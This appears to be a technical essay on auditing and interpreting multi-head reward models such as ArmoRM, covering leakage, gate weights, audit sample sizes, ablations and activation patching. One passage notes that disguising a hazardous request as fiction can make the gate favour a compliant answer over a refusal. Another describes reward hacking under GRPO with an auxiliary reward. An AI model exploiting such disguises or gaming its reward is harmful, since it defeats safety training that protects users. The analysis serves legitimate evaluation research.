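The closest well-studied parallel to a reward model with named heads is the concept bottleneck model. To identify a bird, it first predicts concepts such as "black wings" from a photograph, then predicts the species from the concept outputs. As with ArmoRM's heads, a reader can inspect the intermediate values by name. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) found that the parts of the input that affect the concept outputs did not correspond to anything meaningful, so a concept output can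 be accurate while responding to features unrelated to its name.

Researchers call the extra information in a concept output "leakage". Margeloiu and colleagues found it in models that learn concepts and final labels together. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) also reports it when the concepts are trained first, as ArmoRM's heads are. One task in the paper was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using two concepts that each mark one particular digit. For the other eight digits, both correct concept labels are "no" and give no information about parity. But the predicted concept probabilities still differ from digit to digit, so the second step can use them to predict parity.

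*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a geometric explanation: projecting data onto the directions of the concept weights preserves some of the data's structure. ArmoRM's linear heads are projections of this kind. Its code complexity head was trained on answers to coding prompts, but it also scores the list of synonyms in the model card's example, where it had the largest coefficient. That score may contain information about general quality that helped the gate to rank pairs, in which case the head is in use but its label is misleading.

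Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives definitions based on mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a concept label Cᵢ, its predicted representation Ĉᵢ and the final label Y:

- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)
- Leakage about the task: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Under the first definition, leakage means that the head outputs are more correlated than the ratings themselves. Correlated heads alone don't prove leakage, because helpfulness and correctness ratings are already strongly correlated.

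*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to pass on only yes-or-no concept predictions. This discards the small differences through which information leaks. The equivalent in a reward model would be to round each head's score to a whole grade, but this would also produce many ties between similar responses.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is often a mistake, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. In an experiment with bird photographs, using fewer concepts lowered accuracy more in models that limit leakage about the task. The argument also applies to ArmoRM, a reward model whose nineteen attributes are unlikely to cover everything people value in a response. Leakage may therefore improve ArmoRM's rankings even though it makes the heads' names less reliable.

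The parallel between ArmoRM and concept bottleneck models is imperfect because ArmoRM has less scope to exploit leakage. The second step of a concept bottleneck model can be a neural network that detects complicated patterns across concepts, whereas ArmoRM's score for a given prompt is a weighted sum in which only verbosity can have a negative coefficient.

The definition of leakage about the task also fits reward models poorly. A bird's species is distinct from the colour of its wings, but overall preference is hard to separate from helpfulness, and ArmoRM has heads for overall quality. Because individual ratings are noisy, a head that averages out the noise can carry more information about preferences than the rating it learned from. The definition would count that improvement as leakage.

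A user of a concept bottleneck model can replace a wrong prediction about wing colour with the correct value and see whether the species prediction improves. A new response has no comparable correct value for helpfulness. A researcher can set the helpfulness head to any number and measure the effect on the score, but this shows only how the model uses the head, not whether the head measures helpfulness.

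## Dimensions gated out everywhere or only on some prompts

A dimension with a weight near zero on one prompt may have no weight on any prompt, or it may have a large weight on a few prompts that the researcher hasn't looked at. Deleting the dimension is harmless in the first case, but in the second it could remove the model's main protection against dangerous answers.

In the example model, safety has very little influence on ordinary prompts, which are 95% of the total. On the hazardous 5%, the products of coefficient and standard deviation are:

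| Dimension | Effective coefficient | Standard deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.320 |
| Helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Verbosity | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.019 |
| Correctness | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Coherence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Safety's product is 16 times the next largest, and its covariance share is 99.5%, compared with 0.02% on ordinary prompts. But its gate weight averages 0.0875 over all prompts, less than a quarter of the average for helpfulness.

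Multiplying safety's average weight (0.0875) by its average standard deviation (0.039) doesn't solve the problem. The result is 0.0034, but the average of the per-prompt products is 0.017, five times as much, because safety has its large weight and large spread on the same prompts. Average flip rates can mislead too. Removing safety reverses 48% of pairs on hazardous prompts and 0.5% on ordinary ones, or 2.8% overall. That is the lowest overall rate of the five dimensions, below coherence (4.3%) and correctness (3.6%), but about 85% of the reversals are on hazardous prompts, where a wrong ranking could do the most harm.

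A claim that a reward model uses its safety dimension is therefore incomplete without a specified set of prompts. An audit can make the claim precise by reporting the share of prompts on which the safety coefficient exceeds a stated threshold, the highest coefficient found, and the flip rate for each kind of prompt.

### How many prompts an audit needs

Suppose a dimension matters on 1% of prompts. The probability that n randomly chosen prompts include none of these is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for a sample of 100. To bring it down to 5%, n has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 299 prompts. The same formula gives the sample sizes for other frequencies:

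| Share of prompts where the dimension matters | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

One example is rarely enough to understand how a model uses a dimension. If the model uses a dimension on 1% of prompts, an audit needs about 1,570 prompts for a 95% chance of finding at least ten examples. An audit of 19 heads could also miss any one of them. If each head matters on a different 1% of prompts, 592 prompts give at least a 95% chance of including at least one example for every head.

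If an audit of 299 random prompts finds none on which the dimension is used, the auditor can be 95% confident that it is used on less than 1% of prompts. No finite sample can show that it is never used. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from those the model will receive, and 300 variations on one template are closer to one draw than to 300.

These numbers apply when the auditor can readily tell whether a prompt uses the dimension. This takes little compute in a model like ArmoRM, because the gate computes its weights from the prompt alone and the auditor can read them without any responses. Screening 30,000 prompts takes one pass through the backbone per prompt.

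An auditor who has only rankings with and without the dimension needs more data. If removing the dimension reverses 48% of pairs on the prompts where it matters, and the auditor scores one pair per prompt, they need about 625 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reversal. Near ties on ordinary prompts would produce almost as many reversals, so the auditor also has to record how much the score gap between the two responses in each pair changed.

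Random sampling is inefficient when someone can guess which prompts the dimension should matter on. Fifty prompts written to invite dangerous answers would immediately reveal that the example model uses its safety dimension. But a targeted set finds only the uses that someone thought to test, so a random sample is still worthwhile.

### Zero weight on every prompt

If a model uses the same weights for all prompts, its user can see which dimensions have zero weight. The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* describes nine outputs and recommends combining them into one score with the weights 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0.55 and −0.4. The last five are for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA didn't train the first four outputs, which exist only to match the format of an older model. It also recommends four zeros for its Nemotron-4 340B reward model,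 for the same reason. These outputs have no weight on any prompt, but because they are untrained, they don't count as present dimensions either.

Complexity and verbosity are more interesting, because NVIDIA did train those heads. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang, Dong and colleagues combine the outputs of what appears to be the same 70-billion-parameter model (its RewardBench scores are identical) into a "goodness score":

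0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They picked these weights for best separating chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. The formula omits complexity and verbosity, so neither can affect this score on any prompt. Under the model card's weights, raising complexity by one grade with the other grades fixed adds 0.55 to the score, as much as raising helpfulness by 0.85 of a grade. Whether the complexity head is used therefore depends on the user's choice of formula.

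### Why training leaves a dimension with little influence

In a gated model, the weights come from training on preference pairs. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes a head's weight up or down by an amount proportional to

(1 − P) × (head's output for the chosen response − head's output for the rejected response)

where P is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice. A weight rises when its head favours the chosen response on pairs that the model still gets wrong. A head can end up with little influence for several reasons, and they affect this product differently.

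Redundancy acts through the first factor. If another head already carries the same information, P is high on the pairs this head could have corrected, so little pressure remains.

When a head's outputs vary little, training changes its gating weight slowly. In the example model, coherence outputs vary a tenth as much as helpfulness outputs, so the gradient on coherence's weight is typically a tenth as strong, whether it raises or lowers the weight. The weight then stays near its starting value instead of falling to zero. A model with unrestricted weights could eventually compensate for the small spread by learning a larger weight, since halving a head's outputs doubles its ideal coefficient. A softmax gate has less room to do this because its weights must sum to one.

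Noisy ratings cause problems earlier, when the developer fits the heads. A regression can predict only the systematic part of a rating, so a head trained on noisy ratings tends to have a narrow range, poor accuracy or both. Agreement among HelpSteer2's annotators was 0.43 for coherence and for complexity and 0.55 for verbosity, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness. Agreement on coherence had been 0.17 before Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified the guidelines and discarded unreliable annotations. Coherence ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, averaging 3.64 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.65, about half that of helpfulness ratings. This bunching explains some of the low agreement, because agreement beyond chance is hard to achieve when almost every response deserves the same rating.

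Finally, an attribute may rarely determine which response people prefer in the training data. ArmoRM has five heads for code, but only 50,000 of the roughly one million pairs that trained its gate come from the code dataset. UltraFeedback supplies 340,000 pairs. According to Wang and colleagues, developers usually derive such pairs from its overall score or from the average of its other four ratings, which include honesty. If the pairs come from the average, a one-point difference in honesty changes that average by only a quarter of a point, and differences in the other ratings can easily outweigh it.

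The loss partly makes up for rarity, because pairs that the model misranks contribute more to the gradient. With β at 100, a pair that it misranks by 0.05 contributes as much as 148 pairs with equally large head gaps that it ranks correctly by the same margin. But ArmoRM's gate takes only the prompt as input, so it can raise a weight selectively only if the relevant prompts are recognisable. Requests for weapons or drugs usually are, whereas a dishonest claim can appear in an answer to almost any question, so the gate can't give honesty more weight just for the pairs that contain one.

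### ENCORE and the entropy of ratings

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to set weights from the ratings alone, without training a gate. Their dimensions are safety rules, such as respecting privacy or preventing discrimination. They chose ten rules from a pool of 100 with GPT-4's help and had another language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, rate every response from 0 to 1 under each rule. The responses came from about 70,000 preference pairs in the HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets. The proof and further experiments are in a longer, earlier version, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025).

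For each rule they calculated the entropy of its ratings,

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of responses with rating z. Entropy is zero if every response has the same rating and highest if all possible ratings are equally common. They compared this with the rule's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher rating to the response that people preferred.

Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined. When a smaller model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, rated a larger version of HH-RLHF, the correlation was −0.94 for ten rules and −0.89 for twenty. A version of entropy for continuous ratings gave weaker correlations, between −0.66 and −0.93.

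The pattern is consistent, but it rests on only ten rules, and several of them overlap (one rejects hate speech and another derogatory language). Both rating models belong to the same family. All the rules concern safety, so the results don't show that entropy predicts accuracy for attributes such as helpfulness or code readability.

ENCORE converts entropies into fixed weights, with a temperature τ of 2:

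wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/τ)

This penalty is mild and doesn't come close to gating out any rule. If ratings take the eleven values 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, entropy can't exceed ln 11, so the largest possible weight is √11, or about 3.3, times the smallest.

#### The theoretical argument

Li and colleagues also argue that preference training would by itself give high-entropy rules almost no weight. Their proof uses the same two factors as above. They assume that a maximal-entropy rule's ratings are effectively random, so the difference between its ratings for the better and the worse response averages zero. They also assume that this difference is nearly independent of the errors left by the other rules. The updates to the rule's weight then cancel out over many pairs, so a weight that starts near zero stays there.

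The argument holds for a rule that guesses, wherever training begins. Adding pure noise to a score increases the Bradley-Terry loss on average, so the best weight for such a rule is zero. A softmax gate will approach zero slowly, because the gradient on each of its outputs shrinks in proportion to the weight.

The link between guessing and entropy is much weaker. Suppose a rule gives 1 to every response people prefer and 0 to every response they reject. Half its ratings are 1 and half are 0, so it has the highest entropy that two values allow, but its accuracy is 100%. Entropy depends on how often each rating occurs, not on which response receives it. The theorem defines a maximally entropic rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses higher, so it is a theorem about uninformative rules. The connection to entropy rests on the measured correlations. In the 2026 version, Li and colleagues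 add that entropy is "a smooth proxy for informativeness", which is a fairer description.

ENCORE also gives the largest weight to a rule that rates every response the same, because such a rule has zero entropy, although it can't rank anything. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely with a capable rating model, and suggest that constant ratings could mean that all the responses satisfy the rule. Even if they do, the weight is wasted. The example model's coherence head is close to this case.

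#### Results

Li and colleagues trained heads for the ten rules on a Llama-3.1-8B backbone from an existing reward model, Skywork, and compared several ways to combine the heads. They tested on the safety portion of RewardBench, which has five tasks. One of these, Do Not Answer, contains requests that a model should refuse, and another contains harmless requests that sound dangerous but should be answered.

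| Method | Do Not Answer | Harmless requests | All safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |
| Learned gate, as in ArmoRM | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Random weights | 81.6 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| Skywork, single score | 80.8 | 60.0 | 82.7 |

ENCORE's lead over the gate comes almost entirely from Do Not Answer. On each of the other four tasks, the two methods are within 1.2 points of each other. Averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy gave 87.3 overall, compared with 84.3 for five random rules, so entropy seems to identify useful rules in this setting. The comparison with the gate covers its accuracy but not its weights, so it doesn't test whether preference training gives high-entropy rules little weight.

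The evidence from a second backbone, FsfairX, is hard to use. ENCORE scores 83.1 overall, compared with 80.6 for random weights and 77.7 for equal weights. But its five task scores are identical to those listed in the longer version for the best five rules on the first backbone, where the average is 87.3. Identical scores can't have different averages, so at least one row must contain an error.

ENCORE's weights don't depend on the prompt, which may matter for rules that apply only occasionally. One such rule, that a response "should condemn violence", has ratings with notably high entropy. It is unclear how a rating model should apply that rule to an answer about tax returns, so some of the entropy may come from prompts where the rule is irrelevant. If so, the fixed penalty for high entropy also lowers the rule's weight on prompts about violence, where its ratings may be reliable. A gate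 could restore the weight on those prompts.

### When a low weight is a fault

A low weight is appropriate if the attribute is irrelevant to the prompt, if another head reliably provides the same information, or if the head is too noisy to help. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count for little in mathematics, so a safety weight of 0.001 on a math prompt is not a problem. NVIDIA's four untrained outputs should have zero weight.

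Gating out a dimension is a fault if it makes the model wrong on pairs it will have to judge and that people would decide by that attribute. You can't tell this from the weight alone, or from accuracy on the training pairs if they contain few examples of the relevant kind. HelpSteer2's prompts, for instance, are in English, and Wang, Dong and colleagues filtered out those with snippets of common programming languages because the annotators weren't programmers. A dimension may therefore matter a great deal in code review even if it hardly matters in these data.

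A gate can also give a dimension too little weight on a prompt where it matters. In the earlier comparison between a refusal and an answer that complies with a hazardous prompt, the refusal scored 0.59 higher under the example gate's weights for such prompts. If the user disguises the request as a scene from a novel and the gate applies the weights for ordinary prompts, the refusal scores 0.16 lower. This can happen even if the safety head rates both responses accurately.

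The opposite mistake is to rely on a low weight to keep a dimension from dominating. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies a primary reward for task success combined with a less trusted auxiliary reward. Its training algorithm, GRPO, calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of its group from the response's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that, of eight responses to a hard prompt, none earns the primary reward and two earn an auxiliary reward with weight w. The average is 0.25w and the standard deviation is 0.433w, so each of the two gets an advantage of 0.75w / 0.433w = 1.73 for any positive w. In the paper's experiments, a smaller weight delayed the collapse of training but didn't prevent it.

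The proposed remedy makes the use of the auxiliary reward depend on the response. With R_P for the primary reward, R_A for the auxiliary one and λ for a positive constant, the combined reward is

R = R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

If λ is 0.5, a response that succeeds at the task gets 0.67 without the auxiliary reward and 1 with it, while one that fails gets 0 regardless of its auxiliary reward. An audit of such a model would have to specify a set of responses as well as a set of prompts, since the auxiliary reward has no effect among responses that fail.

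### Decision trees

If a decision tree replaces the weighted sum, the use of a dimension can depend on the pair of responses in a different way. In a post for RLHFlow, Min Li (2025) describes fitting a linear layer to Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a single-score reward model, to predict HelpSteer2's five ratings, as in ArmoRM. He then trained a tree on human preference labels. The tree takes the differences between two responses' predicted ratings and outputs the probability that people prefer the first response.

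At each step, the training procedure picks the attribute and threshold that best separate pairs in which people chose the first response from pairs in which they chose the second. Li limited the tree to three levels, so it has at most seven splits and eight groups of pairs. Every pair in a group gets the same probability, which is the share of the group's training pairs in which people chose the first response.

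If no split in the tree refers to complexity, changing the complexity output never changes a prediction. The dimension is then unused on every prompt, and a reader can verify this from the tree without sampling or choosing a threshold. But because the heads are correlated, a tree that split only on helpfulness would still tend to favour correct answers.

A dimension that appears low in the tree is used only for the pairs that reach it. Suppose a tree prefers the more helpful response if the difference exceeds 0.03, and otherwise prefers the more correct one. Three responses have these ratings:

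| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.50 |

A beats B and B beats C on correctness. But C beats A on helpfulness, and correctness has no effect on that comparison even though the correctness gap is twice as large as in either of the other two. The three preferences form a cycle, which is impossible when a model gives each response a single score.

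#### What the trees split on

Li also fitted trees to human and language model preferences, this time using HelpSteer2's human ratings as inputs. He asked 34 language models to choose between the responses in about 2,450 pairs, showed each pair in both orders, and kept only the choices that stayed the same. He excluded models that were consistent on fewer than 20% of pairs.

The trees for humans and GPT-4o were very similar. Both split first on helpfulness, then on correctness and then on coherence. Going by that description, neither tree uses complexity or verbosity at all to predict these choices. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B split first on verbosity, and on correctness only further down.

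A single tree can be misleading when attributes are correlated, because a slight change in the data may change which attribute a split uses. Li therefore trained 100 trees for each judge on resampled data and averaged a measure of how much each attribute improved the predictions. Helpfulness ranked first and correctness second for the judges that agreed most with humans. Those that agreed least, including Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, relied heavily on verbosity. These findings apply to HelpSteer2's mostly conversational prompts, and verbosity might matter to humans on other prompts, such as requests for a one-sentence summary.

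In the reward model itself, the tree on the 27-billion-parameter backbone splits first on helpfulness, at differences of about 0.03 in either direction, and gives probabilities above 85% when the difference is large. The tree on the 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone also splits first on helpfulness, but uses correctness, verbosity and complexity at lower levels. Both trees were trained on the same human preferences, so they probably differ because one backbone predicts the ratings more accurately than the other. If the helpfulness head is less accurate, there are more errors for the other heads to correct.

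Both versions scored higher on RewardBench than the single-score models they came from (95.4 vs. 94.3 for the larger backbone and 94.5 vs. 93.1 for the smaller). Li's table doesn't include a model that combines the same five ratings with fixed weights, so the gain could come from the ratings, the additional human preference data or the tree.

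## Tests that alter the model

A researcher who has a reward model's parameters can change one part of the model, score the same responses again and see which rankings change. If the model has linear heads and a gate that depends only on the prompt, the researcher can use algebra to predict the exact effect of changing a head or a gate weight. Changes inside the backbone also affect later layers, so their effects are harder to predict and interpret.

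### Holding a head's output constant

To ablate a head, the researcher replaces its raw output with a neutral value. It might seem to matter whether that value is zero, the head's average or something else. But if both responses to a prompt get the same constant k from head i, both scores contain the term cᵢk, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

new gap = old gap − cᵢ × (zᵢ(x, A) − zᵢ(x, B))

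The constant doesn't appear in the result, so every constant gives the same ranking. In the cooking example, the longer answer leads by 0.045, and its raw helpfulness output contributes 0.08 to the difference. With that output held constant, the shorter answer leads by 0.035, whether the constant is 0, 0.5 or 1. The constant does matter when someone filters data by a fixed score threshold, because it raises or lowers all the scores.

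Outputs taken from other responses don't cancel in this way. Suppose the longer cooking answer is given a helpfulness output of 0.75 from one unrelated answer, and the shorter is given 0.45 from another. The longer answer now leads by 0.085, almost twice its original lead. Shuffling a head's outputs among responses removes the information and adds noise, so it reverses more pairs than replacing the outputs with a constant does. For verbosity on the example model's ordinary prompts, the flip rate is 27% with shuffling and 22% with a constant.

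### Setting the gate weight to zero

Setting a head's gate weight to zero also removes its verbosity penalty. For the helpfulness head on ordinary prompts, this changes verbosity's coefficient from −0.225 to −0.025. Replacing the head's raw output with a constant keeps the penalty, so the model still penalises longer answers even though the head no longer rewards them for being more helpful.

Holding a dimension's raw output constant and removing its gate weight can produce different winners. The longer cooking answer loses by 0.035 when its raw helpfulness output is held constant, but wins by 0.005 when the helpfulness gate weight is removed. Removing verbosity's gate weight changes nothing in the example model because that weight is already zero.

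The code on the model card, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, multiplies the gate's output by a correction matrix. Zeroing an entry of the gate's output before this multiplication removes that gate weight. Zeroing an entry of the product instead has the same effect on rankings as holding the corresponding raw output constant.

Once one gate weight is zero, the others no longer sum to one. Without helpfulness, the example gate's remaining weights on ordinary prompts sum to 0.60. Dividing them by 0.60 multiplies every score gap by 1.67, which can't change the order of two responses to the same prompt but does change the predicted probabilities. With β at 100, the longer cooking answer's lead of 0.005 gives it a winning probability of 0.62, and the rescaled lead of 0.0083 gives it 0.70. A researcher who measures accuracy can therefore ignore rescaling, but one who measures the Bradley-Terry loss has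 to say whether they rescaled the weights.

### Retraining the gate without the head

Neither operation lets the rest of the model adjust. To find out whether the other heads could replace a head, a researcher has to delete that head and train a new gate. The table gives the share of pairs that each test reverses on ordinary prompts in the example model. For the last column, the preference labels follow the original score, and the new gate uses the best non-negative weights for the remaining heads.

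| Dimension | Raw output held constant | Gate weight set to zero | Gate retrained without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 45% | 28% | 16% |
| Correctness | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Coherence | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Safety | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Verbosity | 22% | 0% | 21% |

Holding the head's raw output constant measures how much the current ranking depends on that output. Setting the gate weight to zero measures how much the ranking depends on the corrected head. Retraining without the head measures how much the ranking depends on information that only this head supplies.

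When the helpfulness head is deleted, the new gate shifts most of the weight to correctness and recovers much of the original ranking. Deleting the verbosity head, however, also removes the verbosity correction, because there is no verbosity score left to subtract. The gate would need a negative weight to restore the penalty, so the best it can do is rely on raw helpfulness, which hardly helps.

Removing a reward head and retraining the gate produces a new model. If the new model is as accurate as the original, the head was replaceable, but the original may still have relied on it heavily.

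Wang and colleagues compare only whole models in the ArmoRM preprint, and the published version adds only the comparison with fixed weights described earlier. Neither version reports the effect of removing an individual head, so the paper doesn't show how much ArmoRM's accuracy depends on any one of its 19 dimensions.

Such a test would take little computing time. In the published version, Wang and colleagues report that training the gate took less than ten minutes on one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, because they had already saved the backbone's feature vectors. Training 19 gates, each without a different head, would take just over three hours at most. Gates trained from different random starting points will also disagree on some pairs, so a researcher needs several runs with all the heads as a baseline. Five runs for the full model and five for each deletion make 100 runs, which would take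 less than 17 hours.

### Ablation inside the backbone

The choice of replacement value matters again inside the network, because the layers after an altered neuron are not linear and a constant no longer cancels between two responses. Tanwar and Atanasova, who ablated neurons in small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, tried replacing activations with their averages as well as with zero. The results with averages varied much more from model to model, so they used zero throughout. But a neuron may rarely take that value, in which case some of the effect comes from the unusual input to later layers.

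Ablating the harmlessness neurons of a model trained only on harmlessness lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average. Ablating the helpfulness neurons of the helpfulness model lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points. These drops are good evidence that the models use those neurons.

Removing the harmlessness neurons also slightly improved accuracy on helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that neurons for one objective often suppress the other, but the results on individual tasks suggest that the ablation simply made the model's choices more random, which raises accuracy when a model systematically prefers the wrong response. The largest gains were on two sets of pairs from RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 18% to 35% and from 16% to 34%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On the four RewardBench tasks in this group where the model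 started above 60%, accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points. A rise in accuracy after an ablation is therefore weak evidence of suppression unless it takes the model above chance.

### Attribution

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and each one contains two sublayers, an attention sublayer and an MLP (a small feedforward network). Each sublayer adds its output to a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The final vector is therefore the initial word vector plus 64 sublayer outputs. A single-score model multiplies that vector by its output weights w, so the reward splits into one term for each part:

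r = w · (initial vector) + Σ w · (output of sublayer j) + constant

Attribution assigns each sublayer j the term w · (output of sublayer j) or, for a pair of responses, the difference between their two terms. The same arithmetic splits a score gap into contributions from heads, but here it is slightly inexact because there is a normalisation step before the output weights.

A sublayer can also affect the reward indirectly, by changing what later sublayers do, and attribution assigns that effect to the later ones. Suppose an early sublayer marks a factual error by adding 1 to a vector entry whose output weight is zero. A late sublayer responds to that entry by lowering the reward by 3. Attribution gives −3 to the late sublayer and 0 to the early one, although removing either sublayer would eliminate the penalty.

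### Activation patching

Activation patching measures direct and indirect effects together, as *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) points out. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and stores the activations, meaning the outputs of its internal parts. They then run it again on one of the inputs but replace a single activation with the stored one from the other input. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) writes the effect of restoring a "clean" activation in a run on a "corrupted" input as

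effect = M(corrupted run with the clean activation) − M(corrupted run)

where M is any number computed from the output, such as the reward. In the example with the factual error, patching in either sublayer's activation from an error-free response raises the reward by 3. The two effects add up to 6, twice the actual difference, so patching effects are not shares of the reward in the way that attributions are.

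Patching can also miss a component that the model uses. If a backup sublayer lowers the reward by 3 whenever the main one fails to, patching the main one leaves the reward unchanged. Yet the main one supplied the whole penalty in the original run. The two identical heads from the earlier section on overlap pose a similar problem, but a linear head can't react to the change as a backup sublayer can.

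For reward models, the two inputs can be the preferred and rejected responses to one prompt. *reward-lens* offers three versions of the test:

- Noising puts an activation from the rejected response into the run on the preferred one, to test whether the component is necessary for the high reward.
- Denoising does the reverse, to test whether the component is sufficient to raise the low reward.
- Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros and needs only one response.

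Each patch requires another pass through the model. *reward-lens* reports about 10 seconds for attribution on one pair and 30 minutes for patching all 64 sublayers. Patching results depend on the inputs, the size of the patched component and the choice of M. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), following earlier methodological work, recommends treating a patching result as evidence about one specified setup, not as a full explanation of how the model works.

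### Do attribution and patching agree?

*reward-lens* compared the two methods on two 8-billion-parameter models, ArmoRM and a single-score Skywork model. For each pair of responses, it ranked the 64 sublayers by the size of their attribution and again by the size of their noising effect. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

| Pair tests | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
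| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution evidently failed to predict the patching effects, and in the Skywork model it tended to rank the sublayers in the wrong order. On the helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, up to 5.60 for the final one, but patching effects close to zero. The first layer's MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31.

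Each of the six correlations comes from a single pair of responses, so the evidence is much weaker than their number might suggest. The p-values, as low as 0.0002 for Skywork on helpfulness, treat the 64 sublayers as the sample and therefore do not measure how the result would vary across pairs. The paper acknowledges that this is a single-pair experiment but presents the overall conclusion as robust because it recurs across the six combinations.

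It explains this by redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP changes. Redundancy can't account for the last MLP, because only the normalisation step and the output weights come after it. Replacing the last MLP's output at the last token with its output at the last token of the rejected response should lower the reward by roughly 5.60, the MLP's attribution.

A more likely explanation is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position from the start of the text and stops where the shorter text ends, but the reward depends only on the final vector at the last token. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its own activation, so patching the last MLP has no effect. If it is shorter, its last token receives an activation from partway through the rejected response.

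The same procedure may exaggerate the importance of early layers. Two responses rarely have the same word in the same position, so a patch in the first layer combines one word's initial vector with the MLP output for another. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward gap of 6.4 on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. A change that large probably reflects garbled input more than the component's normal role. Patching pairs that differ in a single word, with every other position aligned, would avoid both problems.

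#### The missing gate

The ArmoRM results have a further limitation. Attribution needs one vector of output weights, and ArmoRM has 19 heads whose importance depends on the prompt. *reward-lens* uses the plain average of the 19 heads' weight vectors and leaves out the gate and the verbosity correction. Its patching effects are changes in the same average, so both rankings describe a score that ArmoRM never uses to rank responses. (The average ArmoRM gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 mentioned earlier are probably gaps in this average too.)

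On ordinary prompts, the plain average of the example model's five raw outputs has a correlation of only 0.50 with the real score and orders a third of the pairs differently. The average gives verbosity the same positive weight as helpfulness, whereas verbosity has a negative coefficient in the real score.

The paper's reason for leaving out the gate is that no single direction is right for all prompts. But the comparison uses one prompt at a time, and for a given prompt the coefficients are fixed. The correct vector is then

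w(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) × wᵢ

where wᵢ contains the weights of head i. The same pair of forward passes would supply everything needed to calculate it.

Even with the right vector, patching a sublayer shows where the model computes its score, but not which named dimensions the score uses. A researcher could find out how a sublayer affects the score through each dimension by patching it, recording the change in each of the 19 raw outputs, and multiplying each change by that output's effective coefficient. This works because patches to the response can't change the gate's input, which comes from the end of the prompt.

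#### Adding a direction

*reward-lens* also alters the model by adding a concept to the residual stream. It finds the direction v that separates the activations of contrasting texts, such as confident and unconfident ones, and measures how the reward changes as it adds more or less of v. In Skywork, the reward rose almost linearly for all six concepts tested, with a slope of 0.77 for confidence and 0.71 for hedging.

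The reward rises with both confidence and hedging, which is strange because they are more or less opposites. The two directions may share something else, such as a general difference between the texts in each contrast. In a separate test on two pairs of texts, the same model gave lower rewards to a confident tone than to a hedged one. Two pairs are too few to settle this, but the conflict is a reason to doubt that the "confidence" direction isolates confidence.

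The straight lines add little evidence, because each slope is about 2.9 times the cosine between the concept's direction and the output weights. The reward formula guarantees this pattern if the direction enters at or near the end of the network. The test shows that the reward is sensitive to a direction, but real responses may hardly vary along it, as with coherence on ordinary prompts in the example model.

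### Reward models built from sparse features

A developer can build the score from meaningful components instead of searching an existing network for them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose such a design, SARM, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They object that ArmoRM-style dimensions require expensive ratings and that each dimension is still opaque, since a helpfulness rating doesn't show what made the response helpful.

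A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set, so that each feature ideally corresponds to one concept. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on 50 million text sequences, using the hidden vectors halfway through Llama-3 models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it has 65,536 features, of which it keeps the 192 strongest for any text and sets the rest to zero. They then discarded the upper half of the language model and computed the reward directly from the features:

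r = Σᵢ zᵢ × wᵢ

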